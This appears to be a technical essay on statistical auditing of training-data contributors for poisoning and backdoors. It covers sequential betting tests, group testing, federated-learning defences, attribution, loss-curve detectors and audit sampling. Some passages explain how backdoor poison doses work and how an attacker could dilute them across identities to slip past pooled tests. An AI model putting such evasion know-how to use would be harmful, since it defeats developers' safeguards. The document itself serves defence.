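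Anytime-valid tests remove the problem. The usual explanation is a bet. The auditor starts with one unit of money and stakes it, check after check, on the contributor being malicious, at odds that would be fair if the contributor were honest. The likelihood ratio is exactly such a bet. For an honest contributor the average multiplier per check is 0.01 × 5.45 + 0.99 × 0.955, which is 1, so the auditor's expected wealth never grows. A running quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at every possible stopping point, if the honest hypothesis is true, is an e-process. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, then limits the chance that it ever gets large:

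$$P\left(\Lambda_n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right)\le\alpha$$

So an honest contributor's Λ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when or why the auditor looks or stops. Two flags within the first ten documents are enough to reach that threshold. The 5% limit applies to each contributor separately, so among 995 honest ones, as many as 50 could reach 20 at some point. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 1,000 contributors below 5%, the auditor has to wait until Λ reaches 20,000.

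*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a different kind of audit, in which an auditor searches for groups of inputs on which a finished AI system performs badly. Two of its findings carry over. The first is a way to handle an unknown malicious rate. Before each check, the auditor estimates the failure rate from earlier results and bets on that estimate. The guarantee still holds because the estimate never uses the result being bet on. In their experiments, these adaptive bets generally detected failures more often than bets on a fixed rate. The second finding is that an auditor who knew the weak group in advance could finish in 15 to 25 observations.

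Zhou and colleagues also test the claim that the auditor's own search strategy will find a failure within a set number of attempts. Rejecting this claim means passing the system. They prove that no valid test can reject it before those attempts are over with more power than the test's false-alarm rate, so an auditor can fail a system early but can't reliably pass one early. In their simulations, auditors with rigid sampling plans often passed flawed systems. These auditors were right that their plans wouldn't find a failure, but that was no evidence that the systems were sound.

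### Testing whether anyone is malicious

A developer may want to know whether any contributor is dishonest before trying to find out which ones are. The developer can then test the hypothesis that every contributor is honest, which statisticians call the global null. Rejecting it doesn't show who is dishonest, but it could justify a bigger audit budget.

In *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) let the auditor sample one source at a time and choose the next based on all results so far. The auditor bets from a single pot of money across all sources. If every source is honest, every bet is fair, so the limit on false alarms holds however the auditor chooses sources. The choice affects only how quickly the test detects dishonesty. Their algorithm divides checks between sources that have yielded evidence and sources still little known.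 They prove that its evidence eventually grows as fast as if the auditor had known from the start which source was most incriminating. This long-run guarantee is a serious limitation on a small budget, because with 1,000 contributors and 2,000 checks, the auditor would use every check finding out which sources to focus on.

In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) assume that the auditor observes all k streams of data at every step. They had in mind one model's performance on different kinds of medical image, but the streams could equally be contributors. The auditor keeps a separate betting wealth for each stream and has to combine them into one verdict.

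The standard method raises the alarm when any one stream's wealth reaches k/α. Its waiting time grows with log(1/α) + log k, whether one stream is bad or all of them are. Multiplying the wealths is much faster when most streams are bad, because their evidence compounds, and the leading term of the waiting time shrinks to log(1/α)/k. It is much slower when only one stream is bad, because the other wealths stay around 1 or below and reduce the product, and the waiting time then grows with k log k. Averaging the wealths is about as fast as the standard method when one stream is bad and somewhat faster when most are.

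Bharti and colleagues therefore put half of the money on the average and half on the product. In a simulation with 250 streams and very few bad ones, the product had still not detected a problem after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was about as fast as the standard one. With 75% of the streams bad, the product and the balanced test both finished within about 50 steps, faster than the other tests.

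Five malicious contributors out of 1,000 is a sparse case, so the developer would gain nothing from the product and lose little by including it. The bigger obstacle is that each step requires checking every contributor once. The evidence against a single malicious contributor takes about 200 steps on average to reach the threshold of 20,000, or 200,000 checks across all 1,000 contributors. Having five shortens the wait, but the budget covers only two steps. The test is realistic only where a cheap automatic check runs on everything that arrives.

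## Testing contributors in groups

Sequential tests clear honest contributors sooner, but the auditor still tests each one separately. In a group test, the auditor pools material from several contributors and runs a single test to see whether the pool contains anything malicious. When malicious contributors are rare, most pools are clean, and one negative result clears everyone in the pool.

### Dorfman's scheme, halving and the lower limit

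The idea comes from medicine. As Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett recount in *Group Testing* (2019), the US Army screened conscripts for syphilis in the 1940s with a blood test for each man, and nearly all the tests came back negative. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed a scheme with two stages:

1. Divide the men into groups, mix the blood of each group and test the mixture.
2. Clear everyone in a negative group, and test each member of a positive group individually.

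For n contributors in groups of g, each contributor accounts for 1/g of a pool test, plus one individual test if the pool turns out positive. If each is malicious with probability π, the expected number of tests is

$$E[T]=n\left(\frac{1}{g}+1-(1-\pi)^g\right)$$

In the running example, with 1,000 contributors and π = 0.5%, the best group size is 15. If the tests are error-free, the auditor finds every culprit with 67 pool tests and an average of 72 individual tests, about 139 in total. Even if all five culprits are in different pools, the total is only 142.

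An auditor who can wait for each result before planning the next test needs far fewer tests. The auditor first tests all the contributors in one pool. If the result is positive, the auditor tests half of the pool. If that half is negative, a culprit must be in the other half, which needs no test of its own. The auditor keeps halving whichever half is known to contain a culprit, and ten halvings are enough to find one culprit among 1,000 contributors. The auditor then removes that culprit and starts again, until a test of all the remaining contributors is negative. Finding five culprits takes at most 56 tests, even if the auditor does not know that there are five. An auditor who does know can start from five pools of 200 and needs at most 50 tests.

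There is little room for improvement beyond that. T yes-or-no results can form only 2^T different patterns, and every possible set of culprits needs a pattern of its own. Five culprits among 1,000 contributors can form about 8.25 trillion sets, so

$$T\ge\log_2\binom{1000}{5}\approx 42.9$$

and no error-free scheme can do with fewer than 43 tests. Aldridge and colleagues also give the limit for an auditor who stops short: the chance of naming the right set is at most 2^T divided by the number of sets. With 40 tests that is 13%.

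Halving is slow because each test must wait for the one before. If every test takes a day, 56 tests take eight weeks. A non-adaptive plan can run all its tests at once. Suppose the auditor puts each contributor into each pool with probability 1/6, clears everyone who appears in at least one negative pool, and accuses the rest. By a standard calculation, 143 such pools identify all five culprits and nobody else with at least 95% probability. That is about as many tests as Dorfman's scheme needs, in one round instead of two, but the pools hold 167 contributors on average.

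All these savings depend on malicious contributors being rare. If more than about 37% of contributors are malicious, no scheme guaranteed to find them all improves on testing everyone individually.

### What a group test is in machine learning

Reading 15 contributors' documents takes 15 times as long as reading one contributor's, so pooling documents saves no reading time. A group test in machine learning therefore means training a model on the pooled contributions, or combining model updates that the contributors computed themselves, and then examining the resulting model.

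Counting tests can mislead here, because a test on a large pool involves more training than a test on a small one. In the running example every contributor supplies 1,000 documents, which gives the following totals:

| Scheme, error-free tests | Tests | Documents to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributor alone | 1,000 | 1.0 million |
| Dorfman's groups of 15 | 139 on average | 1.07 million |
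| Random pools, all at once | 143 | 24 million |
| Repeated halving | at most 56 | up to 11 million |

If the work each test takes is proportional to the amount of text tested, Dorfman's scheme saves nothing and halving takes about ten times as much work as testing every contributor alone. Pooling helps when each test requires a large fixed amount of work, such as the hours a person spends examining the model, or when the auditor cannot test contributors one by one.

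When the fixed work of running a test outweighs the rest, testing in groups can save a great deal of effort. Dorfman's 139 tests fit the budget of 2,000 document checks if each test uses no more of it than 14 checks, which take a reader about 70 minutes. Exposing nearly all five culprits by reading alone took 59,000 checks. Even a mixed plan, in which the auditor runs only the 67 pool tests and then reads 59 documents from each of the roughly 72 contributors in positive pools, would need about 4,300 checks.

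The auditor must also know what to look for in the trained model, since ordinary tests miss backdoors. Group tests work for attacks that do visible damage on normal inputs, and after an incident, when the developer has an example of the bad behaviour and wants to know who caused it. I expect the second use to matter more for language models, since a developer who can reproduce the misbehaviour can test for it precisely.

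### When the developer may see only groups

In federated learning, it is often impossible to test contributors individually. The contributors, called clients, might be hospitals that train a shared model on their own patients' data and send only the updated model to a central server. The server's operator could still reconstruct some of the data from a single client's update, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This protects patients' privacy, but it also hides which clients submit poisoned updates.

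Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, proposed a compromise in which the server sees the sums of small, overlapping groups. Their main experiments had 15 clients and went as follows:

1. The server assigns the clients to eight groups of four, so that most clients belong to more than one group. The assignment comes from an error-correcting code, a mathematical design for recovering a message from garbled signals.
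2. In one training round, each group combines its updates by secure aggregation, and the server receives eight combined models.
3. The server tries each model on 100 validation examples. It clusters the models by their performance and by the main direction in which their weights differ. It then labels the best-performing cluster clean and all the other groups contaminated.
4. From the eight results the server calculates how likely each client is to be honest, on the assumption that a group test errs 5% of the time.
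5. The server removes the suspects, and the remaining clients continue under ordinary secure aggregation.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tried two rules for step 4. One removes every client whose odds of being honest fall below a threshold. The other estimates the number of attackers from how many groups look clean, then removes that many clients, starting with the most suspicious.

The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and images of skin lesions (ISIC2019), with up to five attackers. In the targeted attacks, malicious clients gave one class of image the label of another, for instance marking melanomas as harmless moles. The group tests erred in 5.4% of cases on the digits, 9.2% on the photographs and 19.5% on the skin lesions. For the photographs, where attackers labelled horses as deer, the results with five attackers were:

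| Defence | Horses classified as deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| Robust averaging | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number of attackers | 18.6% | 79.5% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Attackers known and removed | 3.7% | 80.5% |

Robust averaging here means a geometric median, which gives outlying updates little weight but does not identify who sent them. The threshold rule nearly eliminated the attack, but it left the model less accurate overall than no defence because it also removed honest clients and their data.

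This was hard to avoid because eight yes-or-no results can form only 256 patterns, while five attackers among 15 clients can form 3,003 sets. Even with perfect tests, the server would identify exactly the right five at most 8.5% of the time. With two attackers there are only 105 sets, and the rules performed much better. If every group contains an attacker, all eight tests are positive and the server would flag every client. Xhemrishi and colleagues limited this design to five attackers because, up to that number, random placement puts an attacker in every group no more than 20% of the time.

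The server can also flag honest clients because their data is unusual, as it did with some clients on the skin lesions. A hospital with rare cases could be flagged this way, though its data may be what would help the model most. With five attackers, the threshold rule reduced balanced accuracy on the skin lesions, which weights all diagnoses equally, to 54.9%, compared with 60.3% without any defence.

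When attackers instead shifted all their labels by one class, which damages the whole model, robust averaging preserved accuracy slightly better than FedGT on the photographs. With five attackers, accuracy was 78.5% with robust averaging, 76.8% with the threshold rule and 49.1% with no defence. In a larger trial with 30 clients, six of them attackers, tested in 12 groups of six, the threshold rule performed nearly as well as removing the known attackers, for both kinds of attack. None of these attacks used a hidden trigger, so the experiments did not test whether the method would catch a backdoor.

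Testing in groups reduces the clients' privacy somewhat. A server that knows the sums of overlapping groups can add and subtract them, and could isolate one client's update if clients were assigned to groups carelessly. In the design for 15 clients, every combination of sums still mixes updates from at least four clients, so each client has the protection of a secure sum over four clients instead of 15. The extra communication is modest, roughly twice that of a normal round, and is needed only once.

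*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also tests clients in groups, but it identifies the malicious ones by reshuffling the groups over time rather than by decoding the test results as FedGT does. Each group has three clients. If a group's combined update harms the shared model, all three get a bad mark, and the system excludes a client with too many marks. If 10% of clients are malicious, an honest client shares its group with at least one of them about 19% of the time, while a malicious client is in a harmful group every time. Zhao and colleagues report that they located malicious clients with over 95% accuracy and wrongly accused no more than 5% of honest ones, but they assume that malicious clients attack in every round. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites FedGT as the group-testing approach, alongside PEAR, which instead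 weights encrypted updates by their similarity.

### Random subsets and sparse regression

When data is held centrally, the developer can train on any subset of it. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train on different subsets to trace a known bad prediction to the sources that caused it. A source can be a single example, a user or a website.

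1. Pick an inclusion probability at random from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and include each source in the subset with that probability.
2. Train a model on the subset and record how strongly it makes the bad prediction.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a regression that explains the strength of the prediction by which sources were present.

Most of Lin and colleagues' experiments had fewer training runs than sources, which left the regression with more unknowns than observations. They solve this with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. LASSO suits cases where only a few sources matter, such as poisoning. Each nonzero coefficient estimates a source's average marginal effect, which is the average change in the prediction when that source joins a random subset.

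To limit false accusations, the method adds a dummy for every source, with random entries that had no influence on training. Any large coefficient on a dummy must therefore be due to chance. The method flags a real source only if its coefficient is above a level that no dummy's coefficient reaches.

For k poisoned sources among N, the number of training runs is

$$M=c\,k\log_2 N$$

where c ranged from 8 to 48 in the main experiments. The table gives the results, with the number of runs worked out from this formula. The experiments on reviews and web images, and one of the two on photographs, started each run from the finished model and briefly retrained it on the subset.

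| Data | Sources | Poisoned | Training runs | Accused who were guilty | Guilty who were found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |
| Web images | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78% |
| Handwriting, by writer | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| Photographs, from scratch | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| Photographs, brief retraining | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |

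Accusations were nearly always correct, and the main error was failing to identify some culprits. Training one photograph model from scratch took 108.5 seconds, so training 12,500 one after another would take about 16 days. Brief retraining took 7.9 seconds per model, or about 41 hours for all 18,700.

The running example has as many sources as the product reviews and would need between 400 and 2,400 training runs. The subsets contain half of the corpus on average, so training from scratch would mean processing 200 to 1,200 times as much text as the corpus contains. That may be acceptable for a small fine-tuned model, but it is infeasible for pretraining unless small models can be used in place of the large one.

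The developer can at least reuse the trained models, because the subsets do not depend on which bad prediction is under investigation. Grouping the sources into blocks and searching for suspect blocks first also helps. Lin and colleagues divided 307,159 reviewers into 308 blocks and poisoned the data of 15 reviewers in two of them. With 1,588 training runs, a search for poisoned blocks and then for poisoned reviewers within them found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false positives. A search over all the reviewers at once found none with the same number of runs.

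### When one culprit's poison is too little

Dorfman's scheme assumes that one culprit is enough to make a pool test positive. This is nearly true for blood tests but may not be for backdoors. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents produced the backdoor and 100 did not. Each culprit in the running example contributes only 50, so a pool with one culprit may test negative.

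If small pools behave the same way, a pool of 15 contributors would need at least three culprits before a backdoor formed. The chance that any of the 67 pools contains three is about 0.2%, so all the pools would almost always test negative, and the auditor would clear all 1,000 contributors, including the five culprits. Their combined 250 documents would then go into the real training run and create the backdoor.

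Halving fails in a worse way. Suppose the backdoor needs all 250 documents. The first test covers everybody and is positive. The second covers 500 contributors and is negative unless all five culprits are among them, which has a 3% chance. The auditor correctly concludes that the other half contains a culprit, but later halvings split the culprits up, so the remaining tests tend to be negative too. The procedure still ends by accusing one contributor, who is honest more than 99% of the time. Testing both halves would reveal the error, because a positive pool could not have two negative halves if one culprit were enough to make a test positive.

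Threshold group testing covers this situation. A pool tests negative if the number of culprits in it is at or below a lower threshold, and positive if the number reaches an upper threshold. Between the two, the result can go either way. If the pretraining figures apply, the lower threshold in the running example is two culprits and the upper is five, and the result for a pool with three or four is unknown.

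The threshold determines which pool sizes give information. Let t be the number of culprits needed, and suppose that a random subset includes each contributor with probability q. Adding a particular culprit to the subset makes a difference only if exactly t − 1 of the other four are already in it, which happens with probability

$$\binom{4}{t-1}\,q^{\,t-1}(1-q)^{5-t}$$

| Share of contributors in the subset | One culprit is enough | Three needed | All five needed |
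|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 38% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 15% | 41% |

Small subsets work best if one culprit is enough to produce the backdoor, and large ones work best if all five are needed. If all five are needed, the auditor can also reverse Dorfman's scheme by leaving out 15 contributors at a time and checking whether the backdoor disappears. But if three culprits are enough, removing one changes nothing. Lin and colleagues saw this with their photographs, where removing up to half of the training data at random had no effect on the poisoned prediction. An auditor who doesn't know how many culprits are needed should therefore use subsets of several sizes, as Lin and colleagues do.

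Lin and colleagues' method can still perform poorly when an attack needs many poisoned sources. With 20 poisoned photographs and about 2,500 runs of brief retraining, it found only 0.8% of them, compared with 59% when the models were trained from scratch. Lin and colleagues believe the results were noisy because the attack needed so many poisoned sources to work. Using six times as many runs raised the share found to 65%.

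A developer needs to measure the threshold for small pools rather than assume it. The pretraining experiments used billions of tokens, so their results may not apply to a pool of 15 contributors, which has only 15,000 documents. In fine-tuning experiments, however, 50 to 90 poisoned examples could be enough to implant a backdoor. The developer can calibrate the test by adding harmless backdoors, in known doses, to pools of trusted material and counting how often the test detects them. If it detects a dose of 50 documents in all 29 test pools, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such pools. This result holds only for backdoors like those in the trial, and an attacker can reduce the dose in each pool by spreading the poison over more identities.

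### Dilution and unreliable tests

Aldridge and colleagues note that too much healthy blood in a mixture can dilute the signs of infection below what the test can detect. The same can happen when a server averages updates, since one malicious client's update makes up a quarter of the average in a group of four but only 0.6% in a random pool of 167. The schemes that need the fewest tests also use the largest pools, so dilution can cancel their advantage.

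When a model is trained on pooled documents, the effect of pool size on detection depends on the attack. Damage to general performance grows with the share of documents that are poisoned, which is larger in a small pool that includes a culprit. One culprit's 50 documents make up 0.33% of a pool of 15 contributors, while all five culprits' documents make up 0.025% of the whole corpus. A simple backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, so a smaller pool may not make it easier to detect.

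Errors also undermine the rule that one negative result clears everybody in the pool. Suppose a test flags 90% of contaminated pools and 5% of clean ones, and has the same error rates on single contributors. These rates are similar to those Xhemrishi and colleagues measured on photographs. Dorfman's scheme then flags about four contaminated pools and three clean ones, and the total rises from 139 tests to about 180. A culprit has to fail both the pool test and the individual test, so on average the auditor catches four of the five culprits and also accuses about five honest contributors.

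If the errors come from chance in training, such as the order of the documents, a third test of those nine or so suspects would clear nearly all the honest ones, though it might occasionally miss another culprit. Like repeated document checks, retesting does not help an honest contributor whose material is unusual, so the auditor is better off reading the final suspects' documents.

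## Using suspicion scores and past audits to choose whom to audit next

Random checks, sequential tests and group tests all treat contributors alike until the first results come in, but a developer usually has some information beforehand. Software can score every document before anyone reads it, and past audits show where problems have occurred. A suspicion score is a quick, error-prone estimate of how likely a document or contributor is to be malicious. Even a mediocre score can multiply the number of culprits an auditor finds, but an auditor who relies on it alone will never check the culprits who score low.

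### Scores that start from a bad output

Training-data attribution scores each training example by how strongly it pushed the trained model towards a particular bad output. The ideal method would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, but that is far too much work. Lin and colleagues' regression on random subsets estimates much the same thing with fewer training runs, and gradient-based methods can estimate it without any retraining.

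A gradient gives the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights. Let L be the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. One training step on an example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the bad output z* by η∇L(z)·∇L(z*), so the step makes the bad output more likely when the two gradients point the same way. Adding this up over several saved copies of the model, with weights w_c, gives the score:

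$$\text{score}(z)=\sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla L(z;w_c)\cdot\nabla L(z^*;w_c)$$

Gradient scores are faster to compute than the regression but cruder, because they treat training as a series of small, separate steps. The regression rarely flagged an honest source. Neither method helps before an incident, because a backdoor produces no bad output until someone uses the trigger. Leaving out one example at a time would also underestimate a large attack, because the remaining poisoned examples would still create the backdoor.

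### Scores from the course of training

A developer with no bad output to trace can look at how the model learned each example, by training for several epochs (full passes through the data) and recording the loss on every example after each one. Models often learn a backdoor sooner than honest material because a backdoor is a simple rule. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this difference as a defence and reports that the loss on backdoor examples falls faster when more of the data is poisoned. The signal is therefore weakest against an attacker who poisons only a small share of the data.

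*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) scores each example by the distance between its whole loss curve and the nearest curves of examples known to be clean. This requires a trusted clean set, but it does not depend on poisoned examples having low losses.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, showed where the rule about fast-falling losses breaks down. When a backdoor worked only on images of one class, the losses on poisoned and honest images overlapped, and the poisoned ones were often higher. In an attack that left every label correct, they were always higher. Gao and colleagues' own method, Telltale, needs no clean set:

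1. Train a model in the usual way and record every example's loss after each epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the model's performance levelled off, because the curves differ more clearly afterwards.
3. Compress what remains of each curve with a small neural network, to reduce noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a curve by how strongly it fluctuates at each frequency.
5. Cluster the results with an algorithm that does not need to know the number of clusters in advance, and flag the examples outside the main cluster.

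| Data and attack | Share poisoned | Poisoned examples found | Honest examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, visible patch | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Photographs, trigger works on one class | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Photographs, labels left correct | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Film reviews, misspelled word | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
| Short questions, added word | 1% | 95.4% | 0.38% |
| Spoken digits, inserted noise | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
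| Photographs, no attack | 0% | – | 1.24% |

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues give the worst results as 95.52% detection and 0.61% false flags, but three rows of this table are worse. Telltale still did well against competing defences, one of which flagged 37% of the clean photographs and another 6.6%. Its misses may also matter less than they seem to. For two other triggers, Gao and colleagues found that the backdoored model failed to give the attacker's label to about 60% of the poisoned images that Telltale had missed.

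False flags are a bigger problem than they appear from the percentages. The attack with correct labels used 25 poisoned images among 50,000. Telltale found 24 of them but also flagged about 305 honest images, so only 7% of its flags were right. It flagged more images, about 620, in the clean dataset, so a developer cannot tell from the number of flags whether anyone has poisoned the data.

The scores become much more informative when the auditor adds them up by contributor. With the same error rates, an honest contributor in the running example would get about six flags over 1,000 documents, and a malicious one about 54. The five malicious contributors would stand out before the auditor read any documents.

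That is not a safe assumption for a large language model. The text experiments trained small classifiers for 50 or 100 passes through the data, whereas pretraining typically uses most documents only once or a few times. The developer could compute the losses afterwards from saved copies of the model. But running a document through a model takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so using 30 copies would take about ten times the computation of a single training pass. The method is more realistic for fine-tuning, where datasets are small and developers often repeat them.

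### A language model as judge

A developer can also prompt a language model to rate how suspicious each document is. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, sometimes with reasons.

In *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) price an LLM judgment at one cent and a 30-second human review at 20 cents. At the same hourly rate, a five-minute check costs $2, so the 2,000 checks in the running example cost $4,000. Having an LLM judge all million documents would cost $10,000. The developer could instead spend that $10,000 on 5,000 more random checks, which would raise the chance of finding at least one poisoned document from 39% to 83%.

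Paying for the judge is still better than paying for more random checks if the judge is reasonably accurate. Suppose it flags 90% of poisoned documents and 1% of honest ones. It then flags about 10,200 documents, of which 225 are poisoned. Checking 2,000 of the flagged documents finds 44 poisoned ones on average, while 7,000 random checks find fewer than two.

Those error rates are invented. Research on judges has mostly measured how well they grade answers, so a developer would have to plant known poisoned documents and count how many the judge catches. According to Ao and colleagues, earlier studies found that judges favour text from their own model, react to small changes in wording, and judge differently after a company updates the model. A judge may also flag translated text or an unfamiliar dialect far more often than ordinary English, which would make innocent contributors look guilty.

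Human labels are the usual way to correct an LLM judge's bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) concludes that a calibration set with human labels is essential for this. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) warns that close agreement with people does not prove that the judge is rating the same quality, and proposes a way to calculate how many human reviews to keep, given how well the judge's ratings predict them.

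### Turning a score into an audit order

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the score}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{honest})}$$

A much weaker score than Telltale's might put 60% of malicious contributors and 5% of honest ones on a watchlist. Before the score, the odds that a contributor in the running example is malicious are 1 to 199. Being on the list multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.05 = 12, and being off it multiplies them by 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42.

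| | Honest contributors | Malicious contributors | Probability of being malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 50 | 3 | 5.7% |
| Not on it | 945 | 2 | 0.21% |

Nineteen in twenty people on the list are innocent, so the score can't establish who is malicious, but it is an excellent guide to whom to audit. The budget of 2,000 checks covers 37 documents from each of the 53 people on the list. If checks never err, this gives an 85% chance of exposing any given malicious contributor on the list. Each of the five malicious contributors therefore has a 51% chance of being both listed and caught, and the auditor finds at least one of them 97% of the time, compared with 40% under the best plan without the score.

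A listed contributor starts with odds 28 times those of an unlisted one, and each clean document multiplies the odds by 0.95. By the same arithmetic, the two are level after about 65 clean documents, which is the point to move on. An auditor who always makes the check most likely to find something would thus read 65 documents from each listed contributor before reading one from anybody else. That takes more than 3,400 checks, so with a budget of 2,000 this auditor never checks the other 947 contributors.

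### What audits of high scorers leave out

On average, two of the five culprits are among those 947. No audit result will reveal them or show that the score missed them. If the developer later retrains the score on the audited cases, the problem gets worse, because all the new examples of malicious work resemble those the score already caught. The score's success rate on audited cases may rise every year while a different kind of attack goes undetected.

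The estimated base rate is also wrong. Suppose there are five culprits among 1,000 contributors, and the auditor finds all three who are on the list. Applying the list's rate to everyone gives an estimate of 57 culprits, and assuming that the unlisted contributors are clean gives an estimate of three. More audits of the same kind would not bring either estimate closer to five.

The remedy is to give everybody some chance of an audit, record that chance, and weight each result by one over it. If contributor i has audit probability q_i, and y_i is 1 for a malicious contributor and 0 for an honest one, the estimated number of culprits is

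$$\hat M=\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

A culprit with a 5% chance of being audited is usually absent from this sum, but counts as 20 when it appears. On average it contributes 0.05 × 20 = 1, so it is counted once. The same holds for any probability above zero, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the score is. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Suppose a thorough audit settles whether a contributor is malicious, and the developer can afford about 100 audits. The auditor audits all 53 contributors on the watchlist and each of the others with probability 5%, which adds about 47 more. To estimate the total number of culprits, the auditor counts each one found on the list once and each one found off it 20 times, because those off the list had a 1 in 20 chance of being audited. If there are three culprits on the list and two off it, the estimate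 averages 3 + 2 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.

Any single estimate can be far from that average. Nine times out of ten the auditor misses both unlisted culprits and the estimate is 3, and in nearly all other cases it is 23. The standard error is 6.2, which is large, but 100 audits drawn entirely at random would give 6.7. In this example, the weighted plan finds far more culprits than the random one (3.1 on average, compared with 0.5) without making the estimate any worse.

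The 47 random audits are too few to clear the unlisted contributors. Even if all 47 are clean, the 95% upper bound is about 58 culprits among the 947. Random audits are more useful as a warning over several rounds, since even one confirmed culprit with a low score is strong evidence that the score has a serious gap.

### Bandit rules

Deciding how much of a limited budget to spend on unpromising options is a well-studied problem, which statisticians call a bandit problem. In its standard form, a gambler has a limited number of coins and a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is exploitation, and trying the others to learn more about them is exploration. In an audit, the arms might be groups of contributors, such as web forums or the vendors in one country, because a single contributor is no longer an option once the auditor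 has exposed it.

A greedy rule always picks the arm with the best record or the highest prediction. An epsilon-greedy rule does the same most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules instead add a bonus for ignorance to each arm's average and pick the highest total. In the best-known version, the total for arm i is

$$\hat p_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

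where p̂_i is the share of past checks on that arm that found something, n_i is their number and t is the number of checks on all arms. Suppose 200 checks of one group of contributors have found four poisoned documents and ten checks of another have found none. The totals are 0.25 and 1.03, so the rule chooses the second group. It goes on choosing that group until it has had about 170 checks, even if they are all clean.

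This rule explores far too much when events are rare. Even if the auditor checked only one group, that group's bonus would take about 250,000 checks to fall to one percentage point, so with a budget of 2,000 the rule spreads its checks almost evenly. A bound designed for yes-or-no results works better. Its bonus after n clean checks is roughly (ln t)/n, which falls to one percentage point after about 760 checks. That is feasible for two or three groups but not for 1,000 contributors.

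### What happened with tax returns

Tax audits provide a realistic test of these rules. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits returns that a risk model marks as likely to need a large correction, in order to recover revenue. It also audits about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within income groups, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The estimate available to Henderson and colleagues was $441 billion. They tested whether one procedure could both recover revenue and estimate unpaid tax.

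The researchers treated the returns in the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Examiners had checked each return almost line by line, so the researchers knew what any choice of audits would have found. Each method could pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The results arrived a year late, as in real audits, so all methods chose at random for the first two years. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted each return's correction from 500 items on the form. The researchers ran every method on 20 different subsets of the data.

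Besides random, greedy and epsilon-greedy selection, they tried a UCB rule whose bonus depended on how much the trees disagreed. Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. Audit a few returns with the highest predicted corrections, if desired.
2. Sort the rest into bins of similar predicted risk.
3. Draw a bin with a probability that rises with its average risk, then draw a return at random from that bin.
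4. Weight the results by one over each return's chance of selection.

One setting controls how strongly the draw favours risky returns, and another guarantees each bin a minimum chance.

| Method | Revenue | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation | Audits with no real correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| UCB | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
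| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from its random part | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The last column counts corrections below $200 as no correction. All the targeted methods raised more than three times as much as random selection, and the differences between them were within the margin of error, but their estimates differed in quality. Greedy selection missed the true average by 16%, and repeating it would not have corrected that error. The 4.3% error for the random part of epsilon-greedy is due to chance in small samples, since that estimate is unbiased in theory.

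Henderson and colleagues consider unbiased estimates essential for public policy, and US government guidance has required them. A developer has no such duty and might reasonably prefer epsilon-greedy. Counting both bias and spread, epsilon-greedy's model-based estimate had a typical error of about 10%, compared with about 25% for the steadier version of adaptive bins. However, a developer can't measure the bias without a separate random sample.

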